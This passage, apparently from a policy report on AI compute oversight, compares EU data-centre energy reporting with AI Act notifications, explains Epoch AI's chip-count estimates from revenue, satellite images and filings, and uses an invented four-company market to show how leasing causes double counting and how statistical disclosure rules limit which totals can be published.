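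The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then test it for serious dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate that model as posing systemic risk.

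The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American draft of 2024. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s running 16-bit calculations would reach it in about 15 days. The Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data as well as the main run, which avoids CCIA's question about what counted as part of a training run in the American draft.

Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 describe two ways to estimate the compute. A provider can start from the hardware and multiply chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, as Avellar and Grunewald do for clusters. Or it can start from the model:

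operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵. That is precise enough to tell whether most models are above the threshold, and far more precise than any information about computing in the energy database.

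Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request a provider's technical documentation, which must include the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. It can also request further information it needs to check compliance, and evaluate the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

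### Why the two lists do not match

| | Data-centre database | AI Act notification |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operator of the building | Provider of the model |
| Threshold | 500 kilowatts of IT power | 10²⁵ training operations |
| When | Once a year, for the previous year | Within two weeks |
| Where the hardware is | In the European Union | Anywhere |
| Names the data centre | Yes | Not required |
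| Counts AI chips | No | Not required |
| Names the customer or developer | Only if it owns or operates the site | Yes |

An official with both lists could match entries only by company name, and only when a developer runs its own data centre. If the developer rents, the database names the building's operator and owner, but the notification names neither. The database also covers only data centres in the Union, while the AI Act covers any model on the European market. A model trained in Texas and offered in Europe has to appear in the Commission's records on AI, but its data centre is not in the energy database. A European site that only runs finished models is in the energy database but not in the AI records.

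The Commission could probably ask a provider where it trained a particular model when checking compliance. The answer would connect one model to one site but would not produce a total.

### What a shared field would add and cost

The simplest way to link the database to the notifications would be to give every data centre a permanent site number, including those outside the Union. A provider would then list in its notification the sites where it trained the model and the chip-hours used at each, and officials could check this against the energy use each site reported. Suppose a provider declares a 90-day run on 20,000 H100s at a single European site. The servers would draw up to 25.5 megawatts and, at 80% of that, use about 44 gigawatt-hours over the run. If the site reported only 30 gigawatt-hours of IT energy for the whole year, at least one of the two reports would be wrong. A figure above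 44 gigawatt-hours would do little to confirm the provider's declaration, since the site may have done other work as well.

A site number would not reveal how many AI chips the Union has, because most chips never train a model above the threshold. The database would also need a count of each type of AI chip at each site. Companies that own both the building and the servers could easily supply this from their inventories, but colocation operators could not, judging by their experience with server capacity. The law would therefore have to put the duty on whoever owns the chips. The owner would report directly to the database under the site number, and the building's operator would only need to confirm who its tenants were.

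The larger drawback is the risk to security. A thief could use a joined record to find out which building had trained which model, and perhaps where copies of its weights were. Lawmakers would also have to let officials who supervise AI use figures that operators supplied for an energy scheme, and operators who already distrust the confidentiality rules might report even less. A site number visible only to a small team at the Commission would limit both risks, and it would add far less work than the 31 data points operators already have to fill in.

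The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would provide only a small part of the information needed for AI oversight. Uptime Institute wants operators to report ordinary and GPU servers separately and to state which measure of capacity they used. This would show which sites hold AI hardware, but the amount would be reported as a performance score rather than a number of chips.

The Commission next plans a public label that grades each data centre from A to G on energy and water efficiency. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, gives 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. According to the European Commission's *EU data centre labelling scheme draft annexes* (2026), the label would show the site's name, type, operator and location. Researchers would then have an official public list of large sites to check against satellite images or planning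 records. But the label can't add a chip count, because the Commission designed it to use data that operators already report (DLA Piper, *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, 2026).

The Cloud and AI Development Act would be a more natural place for a chip register, since it concerns computing capacity rather than energy efficiency. The Commission announced its plans for the Act in April 2025, with the main aim of at least tripling the Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The announcement did not include a chip register or a link to the AI Act's notifications. A chip count would help the Commission track its own target, because without one it could confirm that capacity in megawatts had tripled but not how much more computing power the Union had for AI.

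## Estimates made from company filings, satellite images and power data

No government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so outsiders have tried to estimate the number from company accounts, satellite images and building permits. In January 2026 *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the capacity of the AI chips sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also estimates who owns and uses the chips and keeps a database of large data centres, but the companies it studies have no duty to answer its questions.

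### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia does not regularly disclose how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue and subtracts networking equipment, then another 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price, taken mostly from press reports and analysts. The GB200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation. Epoch uses a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the later GB300.

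Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check this method in late 2025, when he disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million. Epoch's model had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is only 2% too low. In H100-equivalents the total is about 7% too low, because each Blackwell chip counts for roughly two and a half H100s.

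Epoch starts its estimate for Google's own AI chips from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware in 2025, of which about $13 billion was for custom chips and perhaps $12 billion came from Google. To get a price per chip, Epoch estimates what each model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. This gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700 for Google's newest chip, while one research firm estimated $8,000.

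The largest known error was in an estimate of Amazon's chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and analysts' reports that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that figure. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of Epoch's January estimate of the world total. An error of that size is tolerable in a world total but not in a figure for one company. Epoch rates its Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and its Trainium estimates as the least.

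Official figures are not always better than outside estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2025, while the United States Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

### Nvidia's latest quarter in H100-equivalents

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Dividing this total by Epoch's Blackwell prices gives 2.2 to 3.3 million chips, which is too many because the revenue includes networking. Nvidia (2026) reported $60.4 billion for computing hardware and $14.8 billion for networking in the quarter to April, so computing made up 80% of the total. The second row of the table assumes the same share for the October quarter and ignores the small deduction for software.

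| Calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All data-centre revenue at $49,000 or $33,000 per chip | 2.2 million chips | 3.3 million chips |
| Without networking | 1.8 million chips | 2.6 million chips |
| The same, at 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip | 4.4 million | 6.6 million |
| With Rubin chips calculated separately | 4.9 million | 7.9 million |

The last row accounts for Nvidia's sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. The table makes three illustrative assumptions, which are not reported figures: that 80% of this revenue was for computing, that a Rubin chip costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that it does the work of eight H100s.

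The range is so wide because the price per chip is uncertain. Rubin, the newest chip, accounts for 19% of the revenue but more than 40% of the range's width, because outsiders know least about its price. Better information on the mix of chips would narrow the range. For example, if all the Blackwell chips were GB300s, the cheapest would cost $38,000 instead of $33,000, and the high estimate would fall from 7.9 to 7.2 million.

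Price estimates also go out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher costs to honour existing orders and plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year, but has not disclosed how much they will change. If prices rise by 20%, an analyst who keeps using the old ones will overestimate the number of chips by 20%.

### From chips sold to owners and users

A sold chip may sit in a warehouse or an unfinished building for months. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

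Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts much of the remainder in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. Ownership also differs from use. Epoch AI points out that Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as well as the company's other products and cloud customers.

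In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates for five large developers. The method depends on what each company has disclosed. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, is 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

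The evidence for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, is weaker. The power figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The gap could be due to cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or a mistake by OpenAI, which has a reason to be biased as a competitor.

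### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. AI sites combine rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories rarely do. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the machines can draw. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Then they calculate

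IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. A site with 100 cooling units of 1.65 megawatts each and an overhead of 1.1 would have an IT power of 150 megawatts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, so the site could hold 72,000 of them, or 182,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips are H100s, which need about 1,450 watts each, it could hold only 103,000.

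Epoch often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. In this example, a wrong guess would matter more than a typical error in the power estimate. According to Epoch, 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch has the right chip, an error within that range would put the site between 130,000 and 254,000 H100-equivalents.

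At one building in Google's Omaha data centre, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Its *Google Omaha* entry lists 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, but labels the user "speculative". Epoch also reports that analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so its first calculation came to 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to estimate because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover them.

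Epoch estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute on 6 November 2026, but the true share could be between 30% and 78%. In September the database contained 86 sites and covered an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. Epoch uses its ownership estimates, which it derives from its sales estimates, to decide which chips a site contains. Agreement between the databases is therefore not fully independent evidence.

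### What securities filings add

Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, which give information about future capacity as well as past sales. Capital spending is the easiest figure to find but one of the hardest to interpret. Google's parent company increased its capital spending from $52 billion in 2024 to more than $90 billion in 2025, but does not consistently separate AI from other spending. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land and buildings. At those prices, $10 billion could pay for 260 megawatts of finished data centre, servers and networks for 385 megawatts, or land and empty buildings for 830 megawatts.

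An analyst could use Nvidia's purchase commitments as an early sign of chip production. Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion by late October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, although most of that increase was for memory it is buying several years ahead. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule as $69 billion by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the one after that, and the rest later. Libnanews' *Nvidia*, an article on the company's customers, points out that these commitments are not customer orders and do not guarantee revenue.

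Signed leases that have not begun are useful for a similar reason. They do not yet count as debts on the balance sheet, so readers have to find them in the notes to the accounts. They can reveal data-centre space years before anyone installs a chip there. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the same quarter. That total combines rented computing with rented buildings, so analysts can't convert it into a number of chips without more information.

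ABC Color reports that OpenAI will lease nine buildings in Ohio for 20 years, with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity between them, and that Nvidia has promised to cover certain payments if its partners default on the buildings. The guarantee for each building starts separately, the first in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Outsiders can therefore learn about OpenAI's future capacity from its supplier's accounts.

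Filings are much less informative about who has the chips now. Libnanews reports that three unnamed customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, or about $42 billion together. They are direct buyers, so any of them may be a server builder that sold the machines to someone else. Nvidia's geographic figures don't show where the chips end up either, because they are based on where customers have their headquarters. In its annual filing, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

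A company can also change its reporting categories. Nvidia divided its revenue among five markets until January 2026, then changed the categories in the next quarter. To keep a continuous series, Our World in Data (2026) had to merge the old and new figures into two broad categories. Nvidia now divides data-centre revenue between very large cloud and internet companies and everyone else, which helps with estimates of ownership. But Epoch's chip counts depend on the old division between computing and networking.

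Company accounts rarely give the number of chips, and they do not have to identify which sites or customers use them. Companies without public investors usually publish no comparable accounts.

### Rental prices

A rental price index estimates the hourly price of renting a particular chip, such as the H100, on a given day. The compiler averages advertised prices, or prices from reported deals, across several providers. A daily index is available far sooner than quarterly accounts, but it doesn't measure how much computing customers rent. If the hourly price of an H100 falls, customers may be renting less, or providers may have installed more chips.

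The sample also covers only a small part of the market. An index can include only prices that its compiler can see, which favours short rentals and published price lists. The largest customers negotiate long contracts in private, and OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute that way. With few offers in the sample, the average can change even when no provider changes its price. Suppose an index covers 20 offers averaging $2.20 an hour, and the four cheapest, at $1.50 each, sell out. The average then rises 8%, to almost $2.38.

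This matters when analysts use rental prices to turn spending into chips. For the end of 2024, Epoch estimates that Anthropic was spending on cloud computing at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At Epoch's central price of $1.95 an hour, this pays for

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

The same spending would pay for 272,000 chips at $1.50 an hour, or 163,000 at $2.50. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour at the time, but Anthropic probably paid less because it had long contracts and used cheaper chips. A price index based on smaller customers would therefore lead to an underestimate of Anthropic's fleet.

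### Outside estimates and compulsory reports

Outsiders often get information sooner than official schemes do. Nvidia published its October results 23 days after the quarter ended, whereas the European Union's database can take more than 16 months to show a new site. Satellite images show a site while builders are still clearing the land. Outsiders can also study countries that would never report to the American government or the European Union. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

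Satellite images and company filings cannot provide chip serial numbers, chip-hours per customer, a reliable split between training and running models, or a record of chips moved between countries. Companies have this information in their own records, but to get it from every company, including those with something to hide, a government needs the power to demand it.

Outside estimates can still help check compulsory reports for large errors. If Epoch estimates a site's power at 150 megawatts and its operator reports 40, officials should ask why, but they should not treat every disagreement as suspicious. Even if operators reported honestly on all 86 sites in Epoch's September database, about 17 of the reported figures would differ from Epoch's power estimates by more than a factor of 1.4. An operator that left out 20% of its chips would usually escape notice. The estimated range for Nvidia's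 sales in its October quarter spans about 850,000 chips, so a register could miss several hundred thousand chips without contradicting the estimate.

A check is also weaker when both figures come from the same company. If OpenAI had to report its capacity and gave 1.9 gigawatts, Epoch's estimate would agree, but only because Epoch started from OpenAI's own disclosure. Satellite images of the sites would be a better test.

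### Whether public estimates are enough

An opponent of reporting duties could argue that governments already have what they need. Epoch's estimate for Hopper and Blackwell chips came within 2% of Nvidia's own total. Listed companies' accounts are fairly trustworthy because the companies face penalties for misleading investors, and using these accounts costs the companies nothing extra. The European database got answers from 35% of the Union's data centres, even though it is backed by law. A government that wants more detail could buy it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model that is not public.

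This argument is persuasive for national and global totals, where an error of 10% or 20% would seldom change a decision, but it fails for individual companies and sites. Epoch's Trainium2 figure was 1.8 times too high until Amazon voluntarily disclosed the real one. Paying for a second estimate does not always resolve the uncertainty either. *Data Centers 2026*, a datacenterrichness newsletter, reports that Epoch expected Amazon's Indiana site to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

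Company filings can legally omit information that matters for AI oversight. Securities laws require companies to tell investors what affects the value of their shares, and the identity of a customer renting 5,000 chips may not affect it. A developer that wanted to hide a cluster could also rent from several small providers or use buildings without visible cooling equipment.

Public estimates are good enough to justify keeping reporting duties narrow. Governments would learn little from requiring Nvidia to report revenue it already publishes, or from asking for a site's approximate power when analysts can estimate it from satellite images. They would learn much more from the number and type of chips at each site and the identity of the largest customers, which owners and providers already have in their inventories and bills.

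## What totals reveal and conceal, in a worked example

A government that collects inventories and bills from every company still has to add them up correctly. The difficulties are easiest to see in an invented market with four companies:

- A, a compute provider, owns 100,000 chips. It uses 40,000 and leases 60,000 to B.
- B, a reseller, owns no chips. It rents 50,000 of A's chips to L and has no customer for the other 10,000.
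- C, another provider, owns 50,000 chips. It rents 30,000 to L and has no customer for the other 20,000.
- L, an AI laboratory, owns 20,000 chips and rents 80,000. It uses all of them.

All the chips are H100s, and nobody else in the country has any.

### Four ways to count the same chips

Suppose the government asks each company how many chips it owns or leases from others, including any it leases out. All four answer honestly, and their answers add up to 310,000, although only 170,000 chips exist. The total counts chips again each time they are leased: 60,000 from A to B, 50,000 from B to L and 30,000 from C to L. The 50,000 chips that pass from A through B to L are counted three times.

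| Company | At its disposal | Owned | Used | Left after renting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| C | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| L | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 310,000 | 170,000 | 140,000 | 170,000 |

If only owners report, the total is correct, and inspectors can check it against serial numbers. But L, which uses most of the country's chips, appears as the smallest owner, with 12% of the total, and B does not appear.

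If only final users report, there is again no overlap, and the reports correctly show that L uses 71% of the chips in use. The total of 140,000 omits the 30,000 chips that B and C have not rented out. (It equals the overlap in the 310,000 only by coincidence.) This rule also requires reports from many more companies. If 5,000 small customers used L's chips instead, most of them would fall below any sensible reporting threshold.

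Under a third rule, each company reports the chips it has left after renting out, much as financial statistics distinguish net from gross totals. The reports show who controls the chips, including the idle ones, but their sum is correct only if both sides of every lease agree. If A counts 5,000 chips as leased out on 30 June and B counts them only from 1 July, neither reports them and the total falls to 165,000. Officials can find such errors if each company names the other, using a common customer identifier, and states the number of chips in the lease.

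Officials may not be able to remove double counting by deleting repeated serial numbers, because B and L may not know the serial numbers of the chips they rent, and a cloud provider can move a customer from one machine to another. The safest arrangement is for owners to report stock, final users to report use, and officials to keep the two totals separate. Users should report chip-hours rather than chips, because two laboratories can share the same 10,000 chips, one by day and one by night. If each reports 10,000 chips in use, the total is 20,000, twice the real number. If each reports its 12 hours of use as 120,000 chip-hours a day, the total is 240,000, which is the most that 10,000 chips can provide.

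The overlap can change, so officials cannot simply tolerate it. If A leases another 20,000 chips to B, which rents them to L, the sum of chips at each company's disposal rises from 310,000 to 350,000, an apparent growth of 13% even though no new chips have been installed.

### Leases in practice

Real leases form the same kind of chain. Hu's *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* reported in June 2025, citing unnamed sources, that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, would supply capacity to Google's cloud business, which would then sell it to OpenAI. CoreWeave is in A's position, Google in B's and OpenAI in L's, so if all three reported the chips at their disposal, the total would count the same hardware three times. Google also owns chips and uses many of them itself, so an official who saw only its overall figure could not tell how much to subtract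 to avoid counting chips more than once.

Even "owner" needs a definition. ServerNews' *Valor Equity Partners привлекла $5,4 млрд на покупку ускорителей NVIDIA для xAI* describes a $5.4 billion plan by the investment firm Valor to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. Valor's investors would own the hardware, and xAI would pay to run it. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that SpaceX accounts for some of its deals with Valor differently, as "failed sale-leasebacks". In these deals, a company sells equipment and leases it back on terms so close to keeping it that accountants treat the deal as a loan. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, records about $4.5 billion of debt from one such deal in November 2025. In an amended version,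 the *S-1/A*, SpaceX says it owns and operates the infrastructure that runs its models.

Under an "owners report" rule, Valor's fund and SpaceX could both report these chips, or each could leave them to the other. A better rule would require the company that installs and operates the chips to report them, whoever holds the legal title. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures takes roughly this approach for xAI, starting from the capacity in operation at xAI's data centres.

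The chains of companies that lease and resell computing capacity are getting longer. In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease about $40 billion of chips and related equipment from an entity managed by the investment company Apollo, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. SpaceX plans to use them for its own Grok models and for cloud customers. One of those customers, Google, is renting about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). If SpaceX leased a chip from Apollo's entity and rented it to Google, which then sold the capacity to a customer of its own, four companies could report the same chip.

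### What officials cannot tell from a correct total

Suppose the government in the invented market has solved all of this and knows that L used 100,000 H100s throughout June. At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, L performed

100,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

That is enough for one training run above the threshold in the American draft rule of 2024. It is also enough for ten runs just above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, or for about 10,000 experiments of 10²² operations each. L might also have trained nothing and spent the month answering users' questions. The total and the 72 million chip-hours billed would be the same in every case.

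Large developers do mix these uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for running models, whereas research and training had the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. Epoch also estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

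The use of a cluster can also change completely while the owner's chip count stays the same. SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 AI chips, was the original cluster for its Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of it, mainly to ease customers' usage limits on its Claude models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. An ownership register would have shown the same chips belonging to SpaceX before and after the deal. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google.

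Officials also need to know which chips can work together. L's 100,000 chips are in at least three groups: 50,000 that belong to A, 30,000 that belong to C and 20,000 of its own. If L cannot connect the groups, it cannot finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The run takes 58 days on A's 50,000 chips alone. L's total is therefore only an upper limit on what it can train. National totals have a similar weakness. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters, cautions that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

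The number of users matters even more. If fifty laboratories using 2,000 chips each replaced L, every total in the table would stay the same. But each laboratory would need four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while L could perform them in a month. A government worried about the most capable models would have one developer to watch in the original market and perhaps none in the other. Officials could tell the two markets apart if they also calculated the largest user's share, or the number of users in each size class.

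Future capacity is even harder to add up. Suppose L expects to need 40,000 more chips next year and doubts that either provider can deliver them on time. It signs contracts for 40,000 chips with both A and C, and plans to cancel one. A and C each order 40,000 chips from Nvidia to fulfil their contracts. An official who adds up all four commitments would count 160,000 chips, when L needs only 40,000.

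Shortages give buyers a reason to behave like this, because a company that expects to receive only part of its order can ask for more than it needs. IBTimes UK reports an analyst's estimate that SpaceX wanted 30,000 of Nvidia's newest racks for 2027 and may get 20,000. Neither company has confirmed those numbers, and SpaceX may well have wanted all 30,000. If they are right, a total of requests would overstate SpaceX's deliveries by half, which is 10,000 racks, or 720,000 chips at 72 per rack.

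Honest commitments also appear in both the buyer's and the seller's accounts. Google's payments to SpaceX come to about $30 billion over the 33-month contract, which SpaceX would report as future revenue and Google as future spending. A useful form would therefore go only to the buyer, who would state whether the contract is binding, whether the buyer can cancel it, and whether it duplicates another contract. SpaceX uses a similar test for the "backlog" figure in its S-1, which includes a contract once there is an enforceable agreement and mostly leaves out optional purchases.

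Finally, capability can grow even when the number of chips stays constant. If algorithms keep improving at the rate MIRI estimated in 2024, then two years from now L could use the same chips to match the result of this June's 30-day run in less than four days. An official who saw a total of 170,000 in both years might conclude that little had changed. Officials therefore need an estimate of algorithmic progress alongside compute totals, though such estimates are much less certain than a count of chips.

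### What totals show well

Totals are much better at showing growth. Suppose that in the past year A bought 60,000 of its chips, C bought 30,000 and L bought 10,000. The country's stock then rose from 70,000 to 170,000, or 2.4 times. Many reporting errors barely change this ratio. If every owner omits a tenth of its chips in both years, the totals are 63,000 and 153,000, and the ratio is still 2.4.

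The growth figure becomes inaccurate when the set of reporting companies changes. If C, which had 20,000 chips a year ago, ignored the first survey and answered the second, the stock appears to have grown from 50,000 to 170,000, or 3.4 times. Officials can avoid this error by calculating growth only for companies that answered both times. A and L together went from 50,000 to 120,000, which gives 2.4 again. The European Union will need this correction for its data-centre database if more operators respond each year.

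Measured growth also depends on the unit. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly ninefold. Epoch AI estimates that the increase in H100-equivalents over the same two years was 17-fold. The increase is larger in that unit because newer chips do more work per watt. A government that tracked only electricity would have seen about half of that growth.

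Totals by company also show concentration, provided that officials know whether they are measuring ownership or use. In the invented market, A owns 59% of the chips and L owns 12%, but L uses 71% of the chips in use. The real market shows a similar difference. Epoch's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI business add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or between 38% and 51% of the 12 to 16 million that Epoch thinks were running. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million. They rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so a register of owners would show almost nothing for them.

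Sales figures can make concentration among server builders look like concentration among the companies that end up with the chips. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, discusses the widely repeated figure that four customers provided 46% of Nvidia's revenue. Those were direct customers, mostly server builders. Nvidia has also attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud providers, and Epoch AI assumes that this includes chips the providers bought through intermediaries. The two percentages are similar and include many of the same chips, but they describe different companies.

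A government that collects figures for both stock and use can calculate idle capacity, which in the invented market is 170,000 minus 140,000, or 30,000 chips. Idle capacity matters for oversight because owners can rent it out quickly, without any purchase or shipment that officials might notice. If somebody networked all 30,000 chips, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days. But every user that fails to report makes the idle figure too high. The figure also misses chips that a customer has rented but isn't using, which only the provider's utilisation data would reveal.

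Officials can still use totals to look for missing owners. Owners in the invented market report buying 100,000 chips during the year. If chip sellers report delivering 115,000, officials have 15,000 to explain. If several thousand remain unexplained after corrections like those for Malaysia's imports, the country may have an owner that nobody has asked to report.

This test works only when the two totals come from different companies. Epoch AI cannot run the test on its own figures, because it derives its estimates of ownership from its estimates of sales. It also does not explicitly model how many chips smugglers have taken to mainland China. Its totals for sales and ownership would therefore agree even if thousands of chips had disappeared.

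### Publishing a total when few companies report

A total can reveal a company's private figure to its competitors. The purchases in the invented market were 60,000 for A, 30,000 for C and 10,000 for L. If the government publishes the total of 100,000, C can subtract its own 30,000 and learn that A and L bought 70,000 between them. Even if C knows nothing about L, it can conclude that A bought at most 70,000, which is only 10,000 above the true number.

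Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because many industries have only a few large companies. Statistics Netherlands holds that nobody should be able to draw conclusions about a recognisable person or company from what it publishes. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's statistics office, lists three common tests for whether a total is safe to publish. The thresholds in the table are examples, since each office chooses its own.

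| Rule | Withhold the total if | Result for purchases of 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Fewer than three companies contribute | Publish |
| Dominance | The two largest contribute more than 85% | Withhold, because they contribute 90% |
| p% rule, with p = 10 | A competitor could estimate the largest figure to within 10% | Publish, because the error could be 17% |
| p% rule, with p = 20 | A competitor could estimate it to within 20% | Withhold |

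The p% rule assumes that the second-largest company tries to calculate the largest company's figure. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures, the office withholds X when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Here the left side is L's 10,000, which is 17% of A's 60,000.

*Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018) shows that the dominance and p% rules both limit how accurately someone could estimate part of a total. The p% rule states that limit directly, which makes it the better choice for compute. Suppose the purchases had been 45,000, 45,000 and 10,000. The dominance rule would still block publication, although a competitor's estimate could be wrong by 22%. A dominance rule based only on the largest company's share can be too lenient. With a limit of 75%, it would allow publication of a total made up of 70,000, 29,000 and 1,000, from which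 the second company could calculate the largest figure to within 1.4%.

Merola also covers a (p, q) rule, which allows for what competitors already know. C rents chips to L, so it might be able to guess L's purchases to within 40%, or 4,000 chips. It could then calculate A's purchases to within 4,000, an error of only 7%. Public estimates have the same effect. As Epoch AI and others publish better figures for individual companies, an official total protects the remaining secrets less well, and a threshold that was safe one year may not be safe the next.

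Withholding a single number is often not enough. Only A and L contribute to the total of 140,000 chips in use, so L could subtract its own 100,000 and learn A's figure exactly. A careful office would withhold that total, but if it published the stock of 170,000 and the idle capacity of 30,000, anyone could recover it by subtraction. The office would have to withhold the idle figure too, which statisticians call secondary suppression. This soon leaves little to publish in a market this small.

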